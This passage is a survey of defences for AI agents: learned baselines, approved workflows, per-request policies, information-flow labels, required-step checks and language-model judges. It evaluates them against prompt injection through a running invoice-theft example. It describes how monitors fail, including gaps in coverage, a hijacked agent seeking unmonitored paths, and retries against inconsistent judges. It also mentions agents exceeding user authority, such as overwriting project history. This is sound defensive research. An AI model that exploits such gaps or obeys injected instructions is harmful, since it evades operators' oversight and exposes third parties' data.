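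Sequeira and colleagues expect unfamiliar harmless requests to count as uncertain and reach the judge, but their design doesn't ensure this. When none of the learned combinations applies, the version with hand-written checks allows the action by default. The classifier always produces a probability, which can fall outside the uncertain range even when a request is new. In the generated tasks, the classifier settled 96.1% of decisions without the other layers. The drop in harmless runs allowed suggests that the system often blocks unfamiliar harmless requests.

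The attacks differed less between training and testing than the harmless requests did. Sequeira and colleagues took the attackers' goals from the two public benchmarks and paired each with every generated task, so the same goals occur in both. Their system still blocked 91–92% of attacks when they reworded the injected text, which shows resistance to new phrasing but not to new kinds of attack.

### How closely do the tests resemble the training data?

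An automaton of exact sequences has trouble with steps that can happen in either order. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) handles this by learning which tools sit at the same level of a workflow. One of the paper's two simulated agents sends patients to clinic departments. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can consult either first. TraceAegis splits such a run into two shorter sequences, one per department. With 18 departments, it has to learn only 18 of these shorter sequences instead of 306 ordered pairs.

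A language model then summarises the conditions for each sequence, such as which symptoms lead to orthopaedics. A new run is abnormal if it contains an unrecorded sequence or breaks a condition. Checking the conditions can catch an agent that follows a recorded sequence of calls but sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchase requests. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing. Without the split into shorter sequences, the best clinic score fell to 0.756.

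Those scores come from a test in which half the runs were abnormal. The published figures for the best clinic result imply that TraceAegis caught 289 of 300 abnormal runs and wrongly flagged 10 of 300 harmless ones, so 97% of the runs it flagged were abnormal. At the previous section's base rate of one harmful run in 10,000, that share would fall to 0.3%.

The team also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's system for finding software vulnerabilities, which always works through the same five stages, ending with a test of the code and then a report. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted changes to this sequence. One attack made the agent write the report before testing the code. Such a change is easy to recognise because the workflow is almost as regular as a fixed application flow.

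Praetor and Agent-Sentry make more mistakes on harmless work when the test moves away from the training data. The figures for TraceAegis cover only the workflows it learned from:

| System | Harmless test runs compared with training | Wrongly blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues (with DeepSeek-V3) | Same agent and workflow | 3.3% (clinic), 7.0% (purchasing) |
| Praetor, Dang | Same agent and workflow | 2.0% |
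| Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and colleagues | Same agents, new tasks of the same style | 3.6% (classifier), 10.7% (checks) |
| Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and colleagues | Same agents, new tasks of another style | 35.6% (classifier), 20.9% (checks) |
| Praetor, Dang | A fifth of the tools replaced | 24.0% |

The systems and tasks differ, so the table isn't a ranking. But the increase is large in each of the two systems tested under both conditions. An operator who tests a baseline on a random tenth of the log will see a figure like those in the upper rows. Testing it on the latest month, or on types of request left out of training, gives a better idea of how it will perform after a change.

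In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate training from testing more thoroughly. They train their detector only on harmless runs from one public collection, ETO, and test it on three other collections, which cover attacks, ordinary failures and a broad mix of safety problems. The detector turns each run into a graph of steps and their dependencies. Two neural networks then summarise the graph, one by what the steps mean and the other by how they depend on each other.

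Training teaches the networks to place a harmless run close to altered copies that preserve its regularities, such as agents delegating only work that fits their roles, and far from copies that break them. The detector then groups harmless runs into several typical kinds. It scores a new run by the squared distance from the run's summary to the nearest kind, so an unusual but legitimate workflow doesn't have to resemble the average harmless run to score low.

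Zhang and colleagues report high recall with a false positive rate below 1%. If that rate holds for harmless runs from the other three collections, it is good evidence that learned structure can carry over to new tasks. A low rate on harmless runs from ETO is much weaker evidence, because the detector sets its alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of ETO's runs exceed it. A detector trained on one collection could also achieve high recall just by recognising that a run comes from a different collection.

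### Making the work more regular

An operator can also reduce the variety of sequences an agent runs, so that a monitor has less to learn. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) argues that personal agents should reuse tested workflows instead of composing a new one for each request. Careful testing is too expensive for a sequence that runs once, but not for one that thousands of people use. However, a user with an unusual request may find no suitable workflow, so how much security this adds depends on how often requests repeat.

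In *GraphFlow* (2026), the agent chooses from a library of approved workflow diagrams. For a request such as "Send a proposal to customer X", it finds the matching diagram, fills in the customer's name and starts the run. If no diagram fits, the agent can propose a limited edit, but the edited diagram must pass mechanical checks before it enters the library. Unpredictable behaviour can occur only at marked points, where the diagram calls for an external system, a person's judgement or a decision by an AI model.

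This restores much of what made Unix programs easy to monitor. The permitted order is written down before the run, so an operator doesn't have to infer it from a sample of traces. In the invoice example, an approved diagram could limit the lookup to the record of the supplier who sent the invoice, which would prevent the theft of other suppliers' bank details. But a hijacked agent could still choose the wrong diagram or fill in the wrong customer, and a diagram with many AI decisions would bring back much of the variety in action sequences.

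*GraphFlow*'s guarantees about order follow from its design, so they hold even when test tasks don't resemble training tasks. How useful it is depends on how many requests fit a diagram, which the Good-Turing estimate can also help predict. If 30 of the last 1,000 requests each needed a workflow that none of the others needed, about 3% of future requests will need one that isn't in a library built from those 1,000.

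*Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) describes a less restrictive design, in which a language model writes a plan for each request and ordinary software carries it out by fixed rules. The plan can include branches, and the software can fill in some arguments from earlier results. If a tool call fails, the software first tries a prepared recovery. An optional repair stage reinterprets the task only when the plan no longer works.

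Each request gets its own plan, so sequences may still be new from one request to the next, and a baseline of past sequences could raise as many false alarms as before. However, a monitor can compare each run with the plan for that request, and any departure from the plan's permitted branches and recoveries is an error. This comparison doesn't show whether the plan itself is harmful.

The agent also loses some ability to act on what it discovers. If a document mentions a second file that isn't in the plan, the agent can't open it unless the plan has a branch for this or the repair stage changes the plan. This restriction helps against prompt injection, since text the agent reads partway through the task can't directly add a new step. The repair stage restores some flexibility, but it may also give such text another way to influence later steps.

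## What can be checked when the order of actions is new?

Approved diagrams and plans make an agent predictable by restricting what it may do next. An operator can instead leave the order of calls open and check whether each action breaks a condition that must hold in every sequence. Because this check doesn't compare a run with earlier ones, a new sequence doesn't cause an alarm if it meets every condition.

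Unlike a rule that matches known attacks, a condition of this kind also specifies an effect rather than a method. A rule against downloads with certutil doesn't cover bitsadmin, but a ban on downloads from unapproved sites covers both and any future tool, provided the monitor can see the download.

### Three conditions and an unfamiliar run

Suppose the company with the invoice agent also lets it look up purchase orders and pay suppliers. The company sets three conditions:

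- Matching order: the agent may pay a supplier only after it has found a purchase order for that supplier and that amount.
- Privacy: the agent may not send anything from a supplier's private record outside the company, except to that supplier.
- Approval: a payment above $10,000 needs a manager's approval.

Supplier A then sends an invoice in euros that comes to $12,000. It includes the request for every supplier's bank details. The company added a currency converter to the agent's tools that morning, so this run can't match any earlier one.

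| Step | Tool call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read A's invoice | Allowed |
| 2 | Convert the amount to dollars | Allowed |
| 3 | Pay A $12,000 | Blocked: no matching order yet |
| 4 | Look up A's purchase order, which is for $12,000 | Allowed |
| 5 | Pay A $12,000 | Blocked: no approval yet |
| 6 | Ask a manager, who approves | Allowed |
| 7 | Pay A $12,000 | Allowed |
| 8 | Look up every supplier's record | Allowed: the data stay inside the company |
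| 9 | Save the records to a file | Allowed: the data stay inside the company |
| 10 | Email the file to A | Blocked: it contains other suppliers' records |

Stide would have raised its first alarm at the currency converter, which is harmless. The conditions allow the converter and block the theft. They would also block the theft if the agent sent the file a week later, as long as the monitor still had a record of where the file's contents came from.

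To check the payment, the monitor only needs to track whether the agent has found a matching order and whether a manager has approved. That makes four possible states, no matter how many calls the agent makes or in what order. A rule whose result depends on this kind of stored information is called a stateful policy.

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) lists many conditions that apply to whole traces. For example, an agent must verify a customer's identity before retrieving their order, an agent must not use a permission after someone revokes it, and a helper agent must not have more permissions than the agent that started it. Most of the list comes from existing work on agents, and several items resemble rules that programmers have long applied to ordinary software.

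### A policy written for each request

Fixed conditions suit an agent with one job, but a general assistant may have to send money for one request and must not touch it for the next. *Sapien* describes a system from Google researchers in which a language model writes a new policy for each request and ordinary software enforces it.

The policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls. In the system's notation, *read_inbox . send_email* means the agent must read the inbox before it sends an email. Other symbols allow a choice between calls, any number of repetitions, or two subtasks whose steps interleave freely. Two subtasks of three steps each can interleave in 20 orders, and one short pattern covers them all.

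A policy can also store what a call returned and compare the arguments of later calls with it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must list the invoices first, the payment must go to Acme, and the amount must match the list. This is much like the matching-order condition, but nobody at the company had to write it.

Sometimes a call matches more than one subtask at first. If a user wants the agent to forward Acme's invoice and answer a question from Bob, both subtasks begin with a mailbox search. The software keeps each possible match until later calls rule it out, so the agent can do the searches in either order.

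The model that writes the policy normally receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so text injected into emails or web pages can't reach it. A request such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list" is an exception, because it doesn't specify what the agent will need to do. The first policy then permits only fetching the list, and the model writes the rest of the policy from the list's contents. Anyone who can edit the list can influence that part of the policy, although the user did ask the agent to follow the list.

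The researchers tested security by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and could fool every check that relied on a language model reading untrusted text. They counted an attack as ruled out only if the policy permitted no sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a plain list of allowed tools for each request.

| Test | Attacks | Ruled out by a list of tools | Ruled out by the Sapien policy |
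|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The list of tools does well on AgentDojo because many of the benchmark's attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools the task requires, which makes these attacks closer to the invoice theft. On Toolathlon, the policies stopped about twice as many attacks as the list did, but roughly a third could still succeed in the full test.

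Most of the attacks that remained possible, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of text. In one task, the agent must summarize interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection into a "strong hire". The policy permits writing the summary, and no check on the tool, the file name or the order of calls can reveal that the contents are false.

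The policies reduced task completion only slightly. Agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without a policy, and the success rate on the full Toolathlon test stayed within 4%. Some failures came from incorrect assumptions about data the model couldn't access. For instance, one policy specified "London Luxury Hotel", while the database had "London Luxury". The effect on speed was larger. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because the model had to write the policy.

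These results may not carry over to coding agents. The researchers removed a tool that runs any Python program and required conditions on each terminal command, because they couldn't otherwise limit what such tools do. Bash poses the same difficulty, and the agents in *Agents for Everyone* relied on it heavily.

### Labels that follow the data

The privacy condition requires a monitor to track where the contents of a file or email came from. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and combining the labels whenever the data mix. Agent-Sentry also used the source of each value, but it learned from past runs which sources to accept, while information-flow control follows a written rule.

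*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a system called FIDES. A confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read a piece of data. When two pieces are combined, only people who may read both may read the result, so its label is the intersection of the two sets. If A's record has the label {company, A} and B's record has {company, B}, a file containing both has the label {company}. FIDES allows an email to A only if A is in the label of the data being sent, so it would block sending A this file, whatever calls came before.

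An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that mixes the two is untrusted. FIDES permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to it. Applied simply, this rule would stop the invoice agent from working, because invoices come from outside. Once the model has read one, all its later decisions count as untrusted, including the decision to pay.

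FIDES avoids this by hiding the invoice from the model that makes decisions. It stores the text in a variable, which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. If the model needs information about the text, it can ask a second language model that has no tools. Software restricts the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. An operator may choose to base a payment on a yes-or-no answer, because one bit leaves no room for new instructions. The answer can still be wrong, since a forged invoice could mislead the second model into answering yes to "Is this invoice genuine?"

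With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo. It also completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement, by 8% on average with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES. The protection therefore came from the checks, and hiding data mainly let the agent complete more tasks under them.

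The labels don't track information that an agent reveals through its choices. Suppose the agent emails supplier A only when B's price is lower than A's. A learns something about B's price from receiving the email, even if it contains nothing from B's record. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every outwardly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

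Someone must also assign the labels by deciding which mailboxes, folders and websites to trust, and a mistake affects everything that uses data from those sources. *Sapien* adds that systems of this kind approve any action that untrusted data didn't influence, so they give little protection when an agent makes a harmful mistake on its own. FIDES would still enforce its limits on who may receive confidential data.

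### Plans that can't adapt

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines labels with a plan that the agent can't change. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes the entire plan as a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but can't send instructions back to the first. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses these records to allow or deny every tool call.

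*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that FIDES and CaMeL share this separation between two models, but FIDES still chooses its calls one by one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as more resilient to unfamiliar injections than defences that look for specific text, because its decisions depend on where the data came from. The paper also notes that features of Python make it hard to prove in advance how a plan will move information.

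A widely repeated result is that CaMeL completes none of the open-ended tasks in a benchmark called AgentDyn. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, do report this. They built 60 tasks in which the agent learns only along the way what it has to do. For example, a shop may refuse to complete a purchase until the agent enters a code that it has just sent by email. CaMeL completed 0% of the tasks with each of 12 models. These are the results with GPT-4o for CaMeL and some of the alternatives:

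| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT (a plan, plus a check that can permit departures from it) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent (tool permissions that change during the run) | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's 0% attack success rate means little here, because an agent that completes no tasks gives an attacker little to exploit. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to CaMeL's fixed program. Their benchmark is an especially hard test of that design because every task requires replanning, while by their count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. CaMeL may still be useful for ordinary requests, but good results on AgentDojo, including those of FIDES and Sapien, are weak evidence about tasks whose steps the agent must work out as it goes.

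The fixed plan may not explain the whole result. A plan can contain branches, and a capable model might foresee that a shop will ask for a code. Missing or unsuitable policies could also have contributed to the failures. *AutoDojo* (2026), which used AgentDyn to test other defences, left CaMeL out because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, and repeated the published zeros instead. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the result was the same with 12 models, but a score of 0 out of 60 does not prove that success is impossible. A system that completed 5% of such tasks would still score zero about one time in 20.

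DRIFT's results show more clearly how much security reduces the work an agent completes. With DRIFT, the agent completed a little over half as many tasks as the undefended agent, and the attack success rate fell from 37.8% to 0.8%. A defence can therefore let an agent adapt while keeping most of its protection, though the agent still completes far fewer tasks.

### Checking that required steps occurred

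Many procedures require an agent to take certain steps, such as confirming a customer's identity or testing a connection before replacing a device. A check that only looks for forbidden actions won't detect a missing step until the agent tries an action that depends on it. Some steps have no later action that depends on them, so the check never detects that they were skipped.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns a company's written policy into a graph of required steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a separate language model compares the conversation and tool results with the graph, finds the first step the agent hasn't completed, and tells the agent to do it. Software, rather than the model, stores the current position in the graph, and it stores a separate position for each request a customer makes.

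The researchers tested this with GPT-5.4 on simulated customer service. The table below gives the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system, checks only calls that would change a customer's data.

| Type of company | Policy requirements that fix an order | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
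| Retail | 3.6% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The gain was large only in telecom, where troubleshooting has to follow a set order. Both the graph and the separate model seem necessary there. In a smaller telecom test, the full system scored 67.5%. The score was 35.0% when the separate model had only the policy's text, and 32.5% when the agent had the graph but no separate model checked the agent.

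PolicyGuide corrects an agent more than it blocks it. When the agent attempts a change too early, the software removes that call and explains what is missing. It then stops blocking until the customer's next message so that the agent can recover. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent ignores the explanation and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. This may be acceptable for an agent that forgets steps, but stopping a hijacked agent would require a block that stays in place.

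Any check for required steps also depends on complete records. If the log contains no approval for a payment, perhaps nobody approved it, or perhaps the approval system failed to record it. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, proposes to keep these cases apart by asking separately whether the log could have captured the event. For a manager's approval, the possible states would be:

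| What the log contains | Was the relevant logging working? | State |
|---|---|---|
| A valid approval | Yes | Observed |
| No approval | Yes | Unobserved |
| No approval | No, or nobody can tell | Unknown |
| Payment made after the manager refused | Yes | Violated |

An approval marked "unobserved" may still have happened, because the label means only that the monitor didn't detect one when it should have. Brömme also suggests reporting the share of due steps that the monitor has observed. If four steps are due, with two observed, one unobserved and one unknown, the share is 50%. The states need to appear next to that figure, because a missing approval and a broken log call for different responses.

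The proposal is purely conceptual. Brömme hasn't tested whether it detects intrusions or how often it would return "unknown", and leaves others to decide whether a system should block an action with that result. It seems sensible to hold a large payment until somebody finds the approval. But if half of all payments came back "unknown", staff would probably start letting them through without checking. An intruder who can interrupt the logging could also turn a violation into an "unknown", so gaps in the log need their own alarms.

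### Harms that nobody specified

The conditions for the invoice agent allow it to pay the same invoice twice, because after the first payment the order still matches and the manager's approval still exists. Barke and Murali's list includes a rule that would prevent this, which is that a confirmation must belong to a specific action and work only once, but someone has to think of adding it before the second payment.

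They also give an example of a harm that the conditions don't cover. Suppose an agent may answer an email only if the sender's address accepts replies. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then sends a proper answer has met this condition. An operator can prevent this by forbidding every action that no condition explicitly permits. In the invoice run, though, that rule would have blocked the new currency converter until someone approved it. Strict permissions therefore bring back part of the problem with baselines, since they also block useful actions that are unfamiliar.

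A model can write conditions faster than a person can, but they are sometimes too loose. In the Toolathlon test, 16% of the attacks that remained possible used a policy that was looser than it had to be in Sapien's language. Some policies specified the folder the agent could write to but not the file, so the agent could change other files in that folder.

How a log records events can also change the verdict. Suppose an agent must release a file before anyone can acquire it again, and the agent hands the file to a helper. The log might record the release before the helper starts or after it finishes. Barke and Murali point out that the same run satisfies or breaks the condition depending on which order the log uses.

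### Do small gaps in observation add up?

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that separate monitoring is structurally inadequate for agents, however well it works on single actions. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, each action has a 1% chance of escaping it. Over n independent actions, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000.

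The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that whether one action goes unrecorded is independent of whether the others do. Without that assumption, if each of 100 actions has a 1% chance of going unrecorded, the chance that a run has at least one unrecorded action can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the unrecorded actions all fall in the same runs, for example because logging fails completely in one run out of 100, and 100% if every run has exactly one.

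In practice, gaps in monitoring often depend on which tools the agent uses. In McCann's own example, a filter checks an agent's emails but not its web browser, so the agent can send private data out as part of a web address. An agent that uses the browser for every task has this gap in every run, while one that never opens it doesn't have the gap even after 1,000 actions. The share of possible paths that a monitor covers is also a poor guide to the share of actions it covers, because agents use some tools far more than others.

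An unobserved action is also not necessarily harmful. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, and harmful actions are as likely as others to go unobserved, about one in 10,000 runs of 100 actions contains a harmful action that the monitor misses. That estimate is too low for a hijacked agent, which may look for an unmonitored path and use it every time. Even a harmless agent may find such a path by accident when it switches tools after being blocked.

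Repetition can help the monitor too. The invoice theft takes three calls, and if each has an independent 1% chance of going unseen, all three will go unseen only once in a million attempts. Seeing one call is enough only if it looks suspicious by itself. A query for 400 supplier records might, but the email that shows where the data went may not, because it goes to an approved supplier.

High coverage therefore can't guarantee a complete record of a long run, though observation may still detect harm. The same calculation applies to a system that blocks actions but covers only 99% of them.

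McCann instead proposes removing the gaps by design. An agent's code could then only request an action, and a single boundary would check every request before carrying it out. No payment or email could bypass the conditions, but McCann stresses that this wouldn't ensure the conditions are right. If the company had never written the privacy condition, the boundary would check the email with everyone's bank details and send it. Most existing agent frameworks let code act directly, so by McCann's account their developers would have to redesign them to get even this guarantee.

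## Can a language model judge an unfamiliar sequence by its purpose?

The conditions for the invoice agent allowed it to pay the same invoice twice, because nobody had thought to forbid that. A language model reviewing the second payment could compare it with the assignment and detect that the company wanted only one payment, which the agent had already made. The model would not need a past example of the mistake or a written condition against it. Researchers call a model that reviews actions in this way a judge.

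### What the judge has to see

Suppose the invoice agent proposes to look up the records of all 400 suppliers. A judge needs four inputs to assess that call:

| Input | In the invoice theft | What the judge can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Process today's invoices" | Whether the task needs every record |
| Whose permissions apply | Those of an accounts clerk | Whether that person may read the records |
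| The actions so far | The agent has read A's invoice and paid it | Whether the task is already finished |
| The source of each value | The demand for all suppliers' details came from A's invoice | Whether the company or a supplier wants the lookup |

The same lookup would be correct if an employee had asked the agent to check every supplier's bank details for errors. A judge that receives only the call and general rules will therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

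*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing the user's request helps a language model detect forbidden actions. Agents carried out security tests in which the user had declared certain systems or actions off limits, and the quickest route to the goal crossed those limits. Five professional security testers labelled 4,897 tool calls, 7.7% of them as violations. Eight language models then judged the same calls. The median judge caught 0.5% of the violations when given only general rules and the proposed call, but the judges caught 60–94% when also given the user's request. The design of the test guaranteed much of this gap, because the limits appeared only in the request.

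Further inputs helped some judges and hurt others. These are the results for two of them:

| What the judge sees | GLM-5.2: violations caught | GLM-5.2: precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6: violations caught | Claude Sonnet 4.6: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rules and the call | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Also the request | 79% | 40% | 81% | 42% |
| Also the earlier calls | 87% | 50% | 43% | 58% |
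| Also tool results and the agent's reasoning | 86% | 53% | 44% | 58% |

The experts didn't always agree either. On the F1 scale, each expert scored 0.78 on average against the majority of the others. The best judge scored 0.66.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a missing request had the opposite effect. The judge missed the fewest dangerous actions when it couldn't see the user's messages, but it blocked things the user had clearly asked for. A judge that lacks the request probably relies on its general instructions, which in Anthropic's case include more than 20 rules about what to block.

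Text written by outsiders can mislead a judge as well as an agent, so Anthropic's judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This means it can't trace where values came from. For example, when the invoice agent pays into an account, the judge can't determine whether the account number came from the company's records or from the invoice.

Anthropic's judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and missed 17% of a set of dangerous actions. In *ScopeJudge*, the same model missed 57% of violations when given similar inputs. The tasks and instructions differed, so an operator can't infer a judge's error rate from the model it runs on.

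### Dismissing alarms

Canale tested judges on alerts instead of tool calls, in the simulated company described earlier. The model received each alert from rarity-weighted fusion, up to 25 of the events behind it, and information about the people and machines involved. If the model answered "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed the alert. Fusion had detected 39 of the 73 attacks in the simulation.

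| Who reviews the alerts first | False positives a day | Detected attacks lost | Attacks that reach analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | none | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with stricter limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 of 39 | 38% |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 | 37% |

Without the stricter limits, the two models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. An analyst would have noticed only the rise in precision from 57% to 88%, because precision doesn't count dismissed attacks.

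Canale's complete pipeline leaves less to the model. It uses the best of the earlier detectors and then applies three rules:

1. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts.
2. Any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. The model may close any other alert, but only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

In three simulated companies, adding Gemini 4 as the final step reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and analysts still received alerts for the same 61% of attacks. In three new simulations, generated after Canale had fixed the design, analysts received alerts for 57% of attacks, again with 5.8 false positives a day, but Gemini 4 filtered out four attacks that had been detected.

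The zero in the first test is weak evidence of good judgement. Of the 127 detected attacks, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model closed 109 alerts that showed parts of an attack, but each of those attacks had triggered another alert that stayed open.

The 61% is also an average of two very different results. The pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of types held out from tuning. Since the model dismissed none of the attacks it received in these simulations, the earlier stages must have missed all the undetected ones. The model might have recognised a new attack by its purpose, but it never received the ones the detectors missed.

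### Reviewing actions before they run

A judge that reviews actions directly doesn't depend on an alarm. *Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, TokenWall, for personal assistants that keep a memory between sessions. TokenWall audits text just before the text enters the agent's memory, changes whom the agent acts for, becomes part of a tool call or leaves the system.

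For each transfer, TokenWall records the source, the destination, the permissions involved and any sensitive parts, such as passwords or recipients. It adds a short summary of what the owner wants, drawn only from the owner's requests and other trusted signals. In the invoice theft, the record for the last email would show other suppliers' bank details going to A, alongside the owner's request to process invoices. A's demand for the details would count as evidence, not as an instruction.

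Fixed checks stop obvious violations, and a small model on the user's own machine judges the rest. It can allow or block the transfer, remove the unsafe part, or ask the owner. A larger model decides cases that are unclear or could do serious damage.

In the main test, 12.5% of 88 attacks succeeded against TokenWall, compared with 14.7% for the best rival, a difference of two attacks. TokenWall also let through 37 of 38 harmless cases (97.4%) without human review. With so small a sample, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 99.9%. For a service with 10,000 harmless runs a day, that range means between about seven and nearly 1,400 failures. A high pass rate also proves little by itself, since one rival passed all 38 harmless cases but let 45.5% of the attacks succeed.

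The judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' coding agents. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

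OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a reviewer with narrower coverage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewer sees an action only when Codex asks to leave its sandbox, a restricted area of the machine. In the paper's illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

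Having so few denials is convenient for users, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions the reviewer approved. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model could also cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

### Cost and delay

Reviewing every action is expensive and slow. In *ScopeJudge*, GLM-5.2 cost $3.22 per 1,000 calls when it received the request and the earlier calls. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 runs a day of 45 calls each would cost about $1,450 a day. Canale's models took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds per alert. At that speed, checking each call in turn would add between 41 seconds and almost five minutes to a 45-call run.

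False alarms also add up over a run. GLM-5.2 wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless calls at this setting. If its errors were independent, more than 95% of harmless 45-call runs would contain at least one. The tasks were deliberately close to the limits, so ordinary work should cause fewer errors. But even a rate of 0.4% per call, as in Anthropic's test, would affect about one such run in six. Anthropic reduces the harm by telling the agent why a call was blocked, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt instead of ending the session.

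The usual way to save money and time is to call the model only on cases that simpler checks leave undecided. Fixed rules in Claude Code allow file reads and edits within a project. The model settles most other actions with a quick yes-or-no check and reasons at length only about those the check flags. Agent-Sentry's classifier also decides most cases, leaving the rest to its judge. In Canale's simulation, 422,509 events a day led to just 85 alerts for the model.

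In TokenWall's tests, removing the small model increased the share of attack cases the larger model had to decide from 15.9% to 94.3%, and the average time per case from 16.9 to 74.7 seconds. Removing the larger model increased the attack success rate from 12.5% to 20.4%. The complete system added only 0.69 seconds on harmless cases.

This saving depends on the earlier stage correctly identifying the cases it can't decide. If it confidently allows a harmful action, that action never reaches the judge, which is how Canale's pipeline missed most of the unfamiliar attacks.

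### Inconsistent verdicts

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, whereas a language model may not. The measurements vary widely:

- In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a model judged each of 774 agent runs eight times, to decide whether the agent had honestly reported incomplete work. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs.
- In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge compared 50 pairs of chat answers ten times each, at temperature zero. On average, its verdict on a pair changed 6.4% of the time.
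- *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of outcomes changed in an identical rerun, again for comparisons of two answers. The paper warns that safety verdicts need their own measurement.
- Canale repeated the review of 169 alerts and got the same verdicts every time, but found that Gemini 4 with reasoning switched on could still vary.

The first and last tests are closest to a judge's work on agents and are also more reassuring. Comparisons of two similar answers probably contain more close calls. However, a consistent judge can still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake on every run.

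Variation matters more when an agent can try again. If a judge wrongly allows a harmful call 10% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, an agent that tries three times has a 27% chance of getting at least one call through. Anthropic therefore returns control to a person after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session.

### Limiting the model's authority

An operator can also decide in advance which verdicts the model may overrule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, proposes that a mechanical rejection should override a model's approval, but never the reverse. For the invoice agent, the privacy condition would stop the email with everyone's bank details even if the judge approved it. The judge could still block the second payment of an invoice, even though the conditions allow it. The judge could therefore interrupt harmless work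 by mistake, but it couldn't permit anything the conditions forbid.

OpenAI's documentation describes a similar limit for Codex. The reviewer replaces the person who would otherwise approve a request, but it can't widen the agent's standing permissions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that analyzes alarms about Codex using the original request, the tool calls, their results and any approvals. The security team reviews the model's analysis and decides whether to escalate the case.

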